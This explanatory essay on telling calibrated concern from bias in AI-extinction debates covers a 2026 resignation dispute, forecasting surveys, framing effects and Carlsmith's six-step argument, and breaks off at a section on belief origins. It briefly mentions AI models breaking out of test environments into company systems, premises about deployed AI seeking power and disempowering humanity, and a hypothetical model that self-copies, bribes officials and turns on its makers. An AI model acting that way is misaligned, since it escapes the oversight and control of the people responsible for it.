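# How to tell calibrated concern from cognitive bias in debates about AI risk

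## What the labels mean and what it takes to call a view biased

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it could cause human extinction, and many also question one another's judgment. Critics of those who fear extinction call them doomers, alarmists or catastrophizers, and are often accused of complacency or denial in return. Most of these labels attribute a view to a fault in someone's thinking or character. The attribution is sometimes right, because people do systematically overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. But it is a factual claim about a person's reasoning and needs its own evidence.

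### The dispute of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. His criticisms of the two companies differed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks and raced anyway. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that he called the safety work at both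 companies inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake.

Coxon also claimed that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

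Two days after the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, published a rebuttal. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called the extinction talk "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". He granted that Coxon was presumably in a position to testify to common thinking at the two companies, that he was right to accuse them of hubris, and that people were smearing him with false or unsupported stories about his career and politics. Marcus also accepted that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he rejected the step from there to extinction. He argued that a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would still have to bring about the death of every human being, and said he had never seen anyone from Coxon's camp treat that step with sophistication. He also complained that a decade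 of "Doomer" talk had made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in more money after each warning.

In the essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story of extinction by AI on everyone else, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a political culture that has few means of questioning technologists. His objection is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an opinion piece for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) declines to guess whether the executives who have joined the warnings are sincere. Whatever they believe, she writes, such talk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

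These replies to Coxon make different objections. Marcus says the argument for extinction has a gap. Ball objects to who set the terms of the discussion, and Lennard objects to the harms it pushes aside. A reader could accept everything Lennard says about those harms and still think Hubinger's 10% is about right.

### Credence, calibration and bias

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Hubinger's credence in extinction by AI within ten years is above 0.1. Many people in these debates informally use "P(doom)" for their credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls the habit of giving such numbers "pseudo-scientific". But a number is more precise than the sentence "AI could kill everyone", which is compatible with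 any credence above zero. Two people can both agree with that sentence while one thinks the chance is one in a million and the other thinks it is one in two.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred different events and about twenty happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If only five happen, the forecasts were too high, and if forty happen, they were too low. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because the outcome of a single event is very little evidence. For example, someone who gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade also gives a 90% chance that there won't be one, so a decade without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the forecast was too high.

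A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high every morning is biased, while one that varies by a kilogram up or down from day to day is noisy, as people's judgments also are. An opinion isn't biased or noisy just because it is unpopular. Consistency is a useful standard because people can apply it without waiting to see what happens. Someone who gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and extinction by 2050 a 5% chance has made a mistake, since the longer period contains the shorter one.

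These labels don't depend on how anyone feels. Suppose two neighbors live beside a river that has flooded in ten of the last hundred years, with no sign that the river has changed. One lies awake in wet weather and puts the chance of a flood next year at 10%. The other sleeps soundly and puts it at 1%. The frightened neighbor's estimate is accurate, and the calm neighbor's is too low by a factor of ten. Marcus opens his essay by remarking that the television host Anderson Cooper looked pretty worried while interviewing Coxon. Cooper may well have been worried, but viewers couldn't learn anything about the probability of extinction from his expression.

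### What each label describes

Catastrophizing is the only one of these labels with a substantial clinical literature. The American psychotherapist Albert Ellis introduced the term in 1962. *Clinician and researcher responses to the term pain catastrophizing* (Boyd, You and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition, which begins with "exaggerating adversities into something far worse than they actually are". Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy, then applied the word to patients with anxiety and depression. *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing* (Petrini and Arendt-Nielsen, 2020) summarizes Beck's view that such patients automatically assume total disaster is the most probable outcome and do not consider more likely ones.

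These definitions cover two different errors. *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire* (Pike, Serfaty and Robinson, 2021) distinguishes overrating how likely a terrible event is from overrating how terrible an event would be, as when a social snub feels like ruin. The paper treats catastrophizing as a thought process that is more common in people with anxiety or depression but also occurs in the general population. It is not a diagnosis. Therapists try to reduce it with decatastrophizing, an exercise in cognitive behavioral therapy.

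Most measurement of catastrophizing has come from pain research. Rosenstiel and Keefe included a short catastrophizing scale in a coping questionnaire in 1983, and in 1995 Sullivan and colleagues published the Pain Catastrophizing Scale, which has 13 items such as "When I feel pain, I feel like I can't go on". Patients rate how often they have each thought or feeling, from 0 for "not at all" to 4 for "all the time". Pike and colleagues developed a 24-item scale for use outside pain in five online studies with 734 participants. In the largest study, of 500 people, scores on the new scale correlated with scores for anxiety (0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match) and worry (0.72). But when the researchers analyzed the items from all the questionnaires together, the catastrophizing items formed a separate group. So anxious people tend to report more catastrophic thinking, but the thinking and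 the anxiety are separable. The result does not extend to the river case, because nobody checked whether the participants' gloomy expectations were accurate.

The remaining labels come from ordinary speech, and people use them loosely. Speakers can clear up much of the confusion by deciding whether they are objecting to a belief, a feeling, a public statement or an action.

| Label | What it describes | When it fits |
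|---|---|---|
| Catastrophizing | A belief, or a habit of forming such beliefs | The person expects the worst, or treats it as near certain or unbearable, beyond what the evidence supports |
| Alarmism | A public statement or a call to action | The speaker expresses or urges more alarm than the evidence and the stakes justify |
| Complacency | A feeling, a public statement or a lack of action | The person feels or urges less concern, or does less, than the evidence and the stakes justify |
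| Denial | A belief that a person protects from evidence | The person goes on rejecting something that strong evidence has established |
| Doomer | A belief, or membership of a camp | The person has a high credence in catastrophe, or belongs to the movement that warns of it |

A person can fit one of these labels without fitting another. A campaigner who privately puts the chance of extinction at 1% but tells a crowd that it is certain is an alarmist, but does not catastrophize. The reverse is true of someone who expects disaster on poor evidence and keeps quiet about it. In Peter Hall's article *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. They were objecting to the degree of alarm, and a person could make that objection with almost any estimate of the risk. Complacency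 also takes different forms. Coxon complains that OpenAI's staff do not take the danger to heart, and that people at Anthropic see it clearly but carry on regardless. If he is right, OpenAI is complacent in feeling and Anthropic only in action.

Denial is the hardest label to justify, because it presupposes that the matter is settled. Whether AI could cause human extinction is not settled, so thinking it unlikely is not by itself denial. The label could fit someone who insisted that no AI model has ever broken out of a test environment into a real company's systems, since several developers' models have done so in 2026.

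"Doomer" differs from the other labels. The Spectator uses it for people with a high P(doom), which a person can have for good or bad reasons. Marcus uses it for something closer to a political party, and says Coxon "appears to be a card-carrying member". Neither use in itself shows that the person is wrong, although people usually say the word contemptuously, which suggests it. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon called the word doom "kind of silly", given that serious leaders in the industry have publicly said they see a potential for human extinction.

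### What a charge of bias must supply

A critic who attributes Hubinger's "more than 10%" to bias needs to state a standard of correct judgment, show that the figure departs from it, and identify a mechanism that explains the departure.

The standard is the hardest part to find. Floods have records, but there is no record of how often civilizations that build superintelligence die of it, so an accuser has to use a weaker standard, such as the consistency of a person's own numbers, a track record on related questions that have since been settled, or a detailed argument about how extinction would or would not happen. The departure then has to be larger than the uncertainty in the standard. If careful estimates of some risk ran from 1% to 20%, an estimate of 10% would not count as a departure.

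The mechanism has to explain why the error goes in one direction, and there should be evidence for it besides the disputed estimate. Without that evidence the reasoning is circular, because the high estimate is used to show that its author is biased, and the bias is then used to show that the estimate is too high. The mechanism also distinguishes bias from ignorance and bad luck, which can also make a person wrong.

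In public arguments, people who call a view biased tend to start with the mechanism, and often offer nothing else, because it is the easiest part of the case to produce. The explanations for the spread of Coxon's warning are an example. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the warning with earlier ones. Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. One explanation Lichtenberg considers is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a chain reaction in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This may be what happened, but as Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. A cascade would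 explain why so many people came to share the fear in one week and not in another, without showing that the fear is excessive. The size of the audience also does not make Coxon more credible than Leike or Sharma.

Ball's essay has the same gap if it is read as a charge of bias. He explains fully how an industry might get the public, and itself, to believe in its own terrible power. But he sets the probabilities aside, and without them he can't show that anyone's estimate departs from what the evidence supports. (He doesn't need to show this if the essay is read as a complaint about who gets to be an expert.) Marcus does better because he addresses the argument itself and names the step he thinks is missing. If he is right, people who rely on that argument have too high a credence, but this would show only that they are wrong, not that they are biased. He also suggests that people at these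 companies lack broad expertise outside their technical field. That might explain why they make mistakes about war and politics, but a lack of expertise can make an estimate too low as easily as too high.

Anyone who calls Marcus complacent must likewise say what credence the evidence supports, show that his is lower, and identify something that pushes it down. People accused of bias also make such accusations themselves. Coxon told Axios that inside the labs there is sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helps to justify pushing ahead. That claim of exaggerated fear includes a mechanism, but it also needs a standard for how much fear is warranted, as do the claims against Coxon.

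### Clinical words in a public dispute

Researchers have trouble showing that anyone catastrophizes even about pain, where the term has been used longest. In *Let's talk about pain catastrophizing measures*, Crombez, De Paepe and colleagues (2020) mixed items from six pain catastrophizing scales with items from questionnaires on worry, vigilance, distress, disability and pain severity, then had 94 people judge what each item measured. They told participants that catastrophizing meant viewing or presenting pain as considerably worse than it actually is. None of the six scales was a distinct measure of catastrophizing by this definition, and participants thought that most of them measured worry or distress at least as well.

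Crombez and colleagues conclude that no self-report questionnaire could show that someone's belief is exaggerated. That, they argue, would take an objective measure of how bad things really are, a population standard for how much people worry, and an expert's judgment that this person has gone too far. The requirements for a charge of bias are much the same, except that they include the mechanism and leave out what other people think. A high score records how often a thought comes to mind, but it cannot show that the thought is false. Someone whose job is to study how AI might escape human control, for example, will think about catastrophe every working day.

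Doctors can sometimes meet these requirements. A patient with panic disorder may take palpitations for the start of a heart attack, and a doctor can examine the heart. No comparable examination is available for AI. There is a rough population standard. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger is therefore not far out of line with his field, although the comparison is loose, since he spoke of extinction alone and of a single decade. But such a standard shows only whether a view is unusual, and a whole profession can be wrong. An expert is also supposed to judge whether someone has gone too far, but here the experts are the parties to the dispute.

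The subject matter also differs. Half of what therapists mean by catastrophizing is inflating a setback into a calamity, and they can reasonably tell a patient that a missed meeting is not the end of the world. Nearly everyone agrees that the death of all humans would be a calamity, so only its probability is in dispute, and that is a question more about computers, institutions and politics than about anyone's habits of mind. Therapists also aim to help patients suffer less and function better, so they may fairly work on a thought because it harms the patient. But the accuracy of Hubinger's estimate does not depend on whether a lower one would help him sleep better.

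The word "catastrophizing" does some harm in medicine too. In an earlier survey of 3,521 patients and caregivers in 46 countries, described by Boyd and colleagues, 32% found the term problematic or stigmatizing. Boyd and colleagues asked clinicians and researchers what it meant to them. Of the 1,397 who answered, 610 described an overreaction and 45 described faking, which is not part of the definition. Crombez and colleagues propose renaming the scales as measures of "pain-related worrying", partly because the plainer word may prompt clinicians to ask patients what they are worried about. It is reasonable to ask Coxon and Hubinger the same thing, and to ask Marcus what exactly he is ruling out.

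## Stating the claim exactly and checking that its number is stable

A forecast about AI needs an outcome, a date, a probability and the conditions under which it applies before anyone can check it. Hubinger's forecast of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade lacks only the conditions. It doesn't specify whether he was assuming that the companies carry on as they are or allowing for a chance that governments stop them. Marcus's reply, that AI is not going to kill all humans, has an outcome but no date or probability. Read literally, it means 0% for all time. He may have meant something closer to "well under 1% this century", a weaker claim that is much easier to defend.

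The exact date and conditions in a claim matter because changing either can move the answer a hundredfold, even when nobody has changed their mind about AI.

### One panel, many answers

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the panel will track forecasts for three years from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people whose forecasts on short-term questions have proved unusually accurate. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of the ninth round of questions, Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026.

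One question was about a global catastrophe caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Forecasters answered it under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

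| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The largest of these figures is 125 times the smallest, although they all come from the same group answering about the same outcome in one survey. A journalist could truthfully write that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at less than one in a thousand, or at one in ten. The institute summarizes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

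Changing the outcome being forecast matters even more. The institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Expecting one doesn't make someone a doomer, since a single bad train crash caused by AI could meet the threshold. Yet a headline could report both the 62% and the 0.08% as the chance of "an AI disaster".

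Conditions are easy to lose in the retelling. Experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the smaller event would happen by 2035, and one in four that it would happen by 2031, but only on the assumption that it happens at all. To get the plain probability for 2035, a reader has to multiply the experts' 62% by 50%, which gives about 31%. (This is only approximate, because medians don't multiply exactly.)

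"Caused by AI" also needs a definition. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Experts who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main routes that don't involve AI to be substantial risks. If terrorists released a plague after asking a chatbot for help, the two groups might agree on what happened but disagree about whether AI caused it.

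The wording of another question soon mattered. The median expert had given a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Many people would call that a restriction on safety grounds, but it did not count because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released the models.

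An exact claim also includes a date. In an earlier study by the institute, sceptics and worried forecasters disagreed widely about AI risk this century but had similar views about the next thousand years. Asking "by when?" may therefore show that two people who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous mostly disagree about how soon.

### An answer to a different question

To combine the panel's 2% and 10% into a single figure for 2100, a reader has to decide how likely rapid progress is. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Someone who gives it an 80% chance gets 8.4%. The second person would look more than twice as worried, even though both agree on how dangerous slow and rapid progress would each be.

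An early LEAP report misdescribed one of its own survey questions. The institute behind LEAP had asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the scenario that best matched the world. The report instead stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely mirror the rapid scenario. A footnote described a third question, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, explained why it matters.

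Even a perfect reasoner would give different answers to these questions. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%. If the question is what share of panelists will choose "rapid", the best answer depends on how the organizers score forecasts. In a similar example, titotal calculated that a forecaster with the same 23% belief should answer about 35% under LEAP's rule, which penalizes squared error, and about 20% under a rule that penalizes absolute error.

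Few people would do these sums in the middle of a long survey. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the simpler question by mistake. The institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the indirect question because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but anyone can count the panelists' votes, so the forecasts can be scored. titotal agreed that scoring is worthwhile and suggested asking the direct question as well. The error affected one of 18 questions, and Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, thought it had no large effect on the main findings. But we can't tell from the correction which question respondents thought they were answering, so the 23%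 is not a safe weight to use in the sum above.

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard thought very unlikely. A respondent who expected less than that had no scenario to choose. The slow scenario assumes more progress than its name suggests, so anyone using a conditional forecast should read the full description of the condition.

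### Asking the same people in another way

Even an exactly stated claim can include an arbitrary number. Researchers can test for this by asking the same people the same question in different words and seeing whether their answers change.

The best evidence of this kind comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June through October 2022. Hadshar's account, written with the institute, describes 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or other large-scale dangers. They worked through four stages, beginning with private forecasts and moving on to team discussion, and wrote out their reasons. Karger explains the incentives in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts and paid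 prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. It couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so it asked participants for their own beliefs and also rewarded them for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say.

By the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people within a five-year period, their figures were 2.13% and 12%. The difference between that 12% and the 10% from LEAP in 2026 doesn't show that experts have become less concerned, because the two groups contain different people and the LEAP figure is conditional on rapid progress. The tournament's best-known numbers, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, are for extinction from any cause. They are easy to confuse with the AI figures, as Karger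 himself did at one point when speaking from memory.

Karger also reports that the AI experts started at 6% on extinction by AI and finished at 3%, while the superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. Arguments or news during those months may have moved the experts, and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. The gap between the groups halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate remained close to ten times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported no correlation between accuracy on the short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk, so those scores can't settle which group to trust.

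The institute also put the same questions to several hundred members of the public online. Their median probability for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. The institute then asked the same people again, but this time it showed them a list of events of known probability, including rare ones such as being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller than 2%. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

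Nobody had learned anything about AI between the two surveys. But the institute had changed two things at once, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. The form of the answer may have mattered, because people who answer in percentages tend to think in whole numbers, and 1% feels like the bottom of the scale. Phrases like "1 in a million" have no such floor. The list of examples may also have mattered, since it could have taught people what small probabilities look like or simply put very small numbers in their heads. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with percentages and "1 in X" each tested with and without the examples. When the institute removed the rarest examples in a further round, several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list, so the examples had some effect, but we still don't know how much the form of the answer contributed.

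Karger suggests that the people who picked the bottom of the list may be badly miscalibrated, or may be trying to communicate that the risk is very low. If they mean "negligible", both the 2% and the 1 in 30 million are rough translations of that word, and nobody should use either as a credence in a calculation. A 2% risk is far from negligible, since an airline with that record would lose one flight in every fifty. Karger tells a similar story about Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan was asked on a podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was optimistic, then put it at perhaps 15%.

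Examples of known risks can raise estimates as well as lower them, so the smaller number isn't necessarily the more accurate one. The research that *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews gives some support to the idea that percentages inflate estimates, since it found that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. But when Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez in the interview for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, and the right answer is around 1 in 50,000. The example helped because she suspected that stings now kill more people than lightning does, so she could reason from the lightning figure. Extinction by AI has no similar event with a known frequency, and Karger acknowledges that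 moving from one kind of question to the other is a hard leap.

As of September 2024 the institute had not run the "1 in X" test on experts or superforecasters. Their answers might well change less than the public's, because many of them had thought about the questions before and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But the public's answer moved so far that even a much weaker effect would matter. If rewording lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of only a hundred, it would become 0.03%. Large estimates, such as Hubinger's "more than 10%", leave less room for this confusion because most people have a feel for 1 in 10. Readers therefore have more reason to check how the question was worded when the estimate is small.

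### Anchors, stories and lists

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the wording of a question can change the probability people give. Three of their findings are especially useful for judging a P(doom), because each suggests a way to test your own estimate.

**Anchoring** is the tendency to make estimates that are too close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

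The lowest probability on the institute's list of examples may have anchored people as that wheel did. The tournament's background materials also contained possible anchors, in the form of earlier published estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5%. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Both had a point. A considered estimate by someone who has studied the subject contains more information than a wheel does, so it deserves some weight, but ten people who all take their 5% from the same source have produced only one estimate between them. A simple precaution is to write down a number before looking at anyone else's.

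**The conjunction fallacy** is judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. In a study published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second description can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it because it sounded more like Linda.

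The same paper includes a test of professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Their average was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the forecast less likely to come true, but it also supplied a reason for the suspension, and the forecasters rated the two events together as more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

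The **unpacking effect** occurs when the probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that Stanford students put the chance that a random American death was due to natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Naming a cause brings it to mind, and people give little weight to causes they haven't thought of. The 73% was closer to the truth, since natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths. So a gap between the two answers shows that the estimates are inconsistent, but not that the lower one is right.

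In arguments about AI, unpacking favors whoever writes the list. Someone who separately estimates the chances of catastrophe from engineered diseases, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and loss of control will probably reach a higher total than someone who answers a single question about AI catastrophe. A list of ways things could go well has the opposite effect. After reading that governments might act in time, engineers might solve alignment, progress might stall, or AI systems might turn out to be easy to correct, a person may feel safer without having any new evidence. The fairest procedure is to unpack the good and bad outcomes equally finely, then check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

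### Multiplying through Carlsmith's six steps

Forecasters add probabilities when they split a danger into alternative routes. They can also split a single route into successive steps that must all happen, and multiply the probabilities of those steps. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI systems will escape human control and permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070. Carlsmith counted this as an existential catastrophe, which he defined as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his figure covers more than extinction.

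He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's credence in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek unintended power than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
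| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He could have been responding to new evidence or judging the old evidence differently, and it is worth asking anyone who revises a figure which they did.

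The great merit of this method is that other people can see where they disagree. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain, but agrees with Carlsmith on the rest, gets about 8%. Becoming certain of the second as well brings the total to just under 10%. Marcus, who accepts that superintelligence will presumably arrive but doubts that it could kill everyone, could accept the early premises and put a very low number on the fifth. (Even that would answer a slightly different question, since people can lose power permanently without dying.)

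But the product is less stable than any of the judgments behind it. If Carlsmith had made his probability for each of the first five premises ten percentage points higher, he would have reached 12%. If he had made each ten points lower, he would have reached 1.8%. Few people can tell whether their credence in such a premise is 40% or 50%, and errors in the same direction compound when the probabilities are multiplied.

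Multiplying the probabilities of each step may often give too low an answer, partly because people are reluctant to state extreme probabilities. Suppose six steps are each 98% likely, which gives 89% for all six. A cautious forecaster who says 85% for each will get 38%. People also forget to assume, when judging each step, that the earlier ones have happened. By the fourth premise of Carlsmith's argument, the reader should be imagining a world in which safe systems have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones, and by the fifth, a world where AI has already done enormous damage. Events that would be surprising today might be much less surprising in those worlds.

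The election forecaster Nate Silver ran into this problem in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got about 2% overall. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the stages were clearly related, because a candidate who has survived the first three is probably stronger than he looked at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction by AI, uses this case as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

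Multiplying the probabilities of the premises also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. The Alignment Newsletter's summary of the report notes that Carlsmith's 5% is therefore a lower bound, and that he would raise it by a couple of percentage points to allow for scenarios that violate one of his premises. People tend to make such allowances too small. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When they removed several major branches, the share that people assigned to "all other problems" rose from about 8% to 14%, although it should have risen to 47%.

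Yet splitting an argument can also make the answer too high. Someone who avoids probabilities near 100% will usually avoid those near zero too. If one of the six steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a forecaster who gives it 5% because 5% sounds sceptical has inflated the product fiftyfold. A critic who thinks the argument has a fatal gap should therefore give that step a very low probability and defend it, instead of slightly lowering all six. The newsletter's writer, Rohin Shah, filled in the six steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. The agreement is mildly reassuring about the individual judgments, but it doesn't test the choice of steps, because both men used the same ones.

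A vivid story pushes the number up in a different way. A novelist might describe a model that copies itself onto rented servers, makes a fortune in the markets, bribes officials in three countries and turns on its makers. Each event makes the next easier to believe, just as the invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in 1982, but each one also lowers the chance that the whole story happens. Reassuring stories work in the same way. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to trigger protective mandates before a catastrophe could kill 10% of humanity. For that to happen, the warning has to come early enough, governments have to respond, and the mandates have to work. This may be a good argument, but the probabilities of its steps should be multiplied too.

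If a person's overall estimate differs from the product of the probabilities they give each step, either number could be wrong. Suppose someone feels that the risk is 30%, agrees with all six of Carlsmith's figures, which multiply to about 5%, and thinks that other routes add 3 points. About 22 points are unaccounted for. A good story may have raised the overall estimate, or the person may not really believe one of the six figures. It is more useful to find out which explanation is right than to average the two numbers.

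### Checks to run on any P(doom)

These checks need no knowledge of AI. An estimate of 0.001% or 90% could pass all of them and still be badly wrong, but one that fails any of them needs to be corrected before people argue about what it implies.

1. Write the claim in one sentence with its outcome, date and conditions. Would two people who disagree about AI agree afterwards on whether it had happened?
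2. Move the date later, or widen the outcome from extinction to the death of 10% of humanity. The probability should stay the same or rise.
3. Estimate the chance that the catastrophe does not happen, preferably on another day. The two answers should add up to 100%.
4. Convert the percentage to "1 in X" and compare it with a familiar risk. Someone who winces at "1 in 50" didn't mean 2%.
5. Estimate the risk separately for slow and rapid progress, or for any other pair of conditions that covers every case. The overall figure has to lie between the two.
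6. Take one detail out of the story behind the number. If the catastrophe now seems less likely, the story was doing some of the work.
7. Break the argument into steps, multiply them, add something for other routes, and compare the total with the original figure.

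## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Two people can agree on what a claim means and on the number attached to it, and one of them may still dismiss it because of where it came from. A critic may say that a researcher fears AI because he grew up on science fiction, or that an investor is calm because she owns shares in AI companies. Both explanations could be true. They usually matter less than the critic thinks, but they sometimes matter, and we can estimate how much.

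### Doing the sums first

In a 1941 essay, the writer C. S. Lewis imagined going through his accounts and concluding that he had a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects this is wishful thinking has to check his arithmetic, because studying his psychology can't show whether he made a mistake. His wishes are relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the error.

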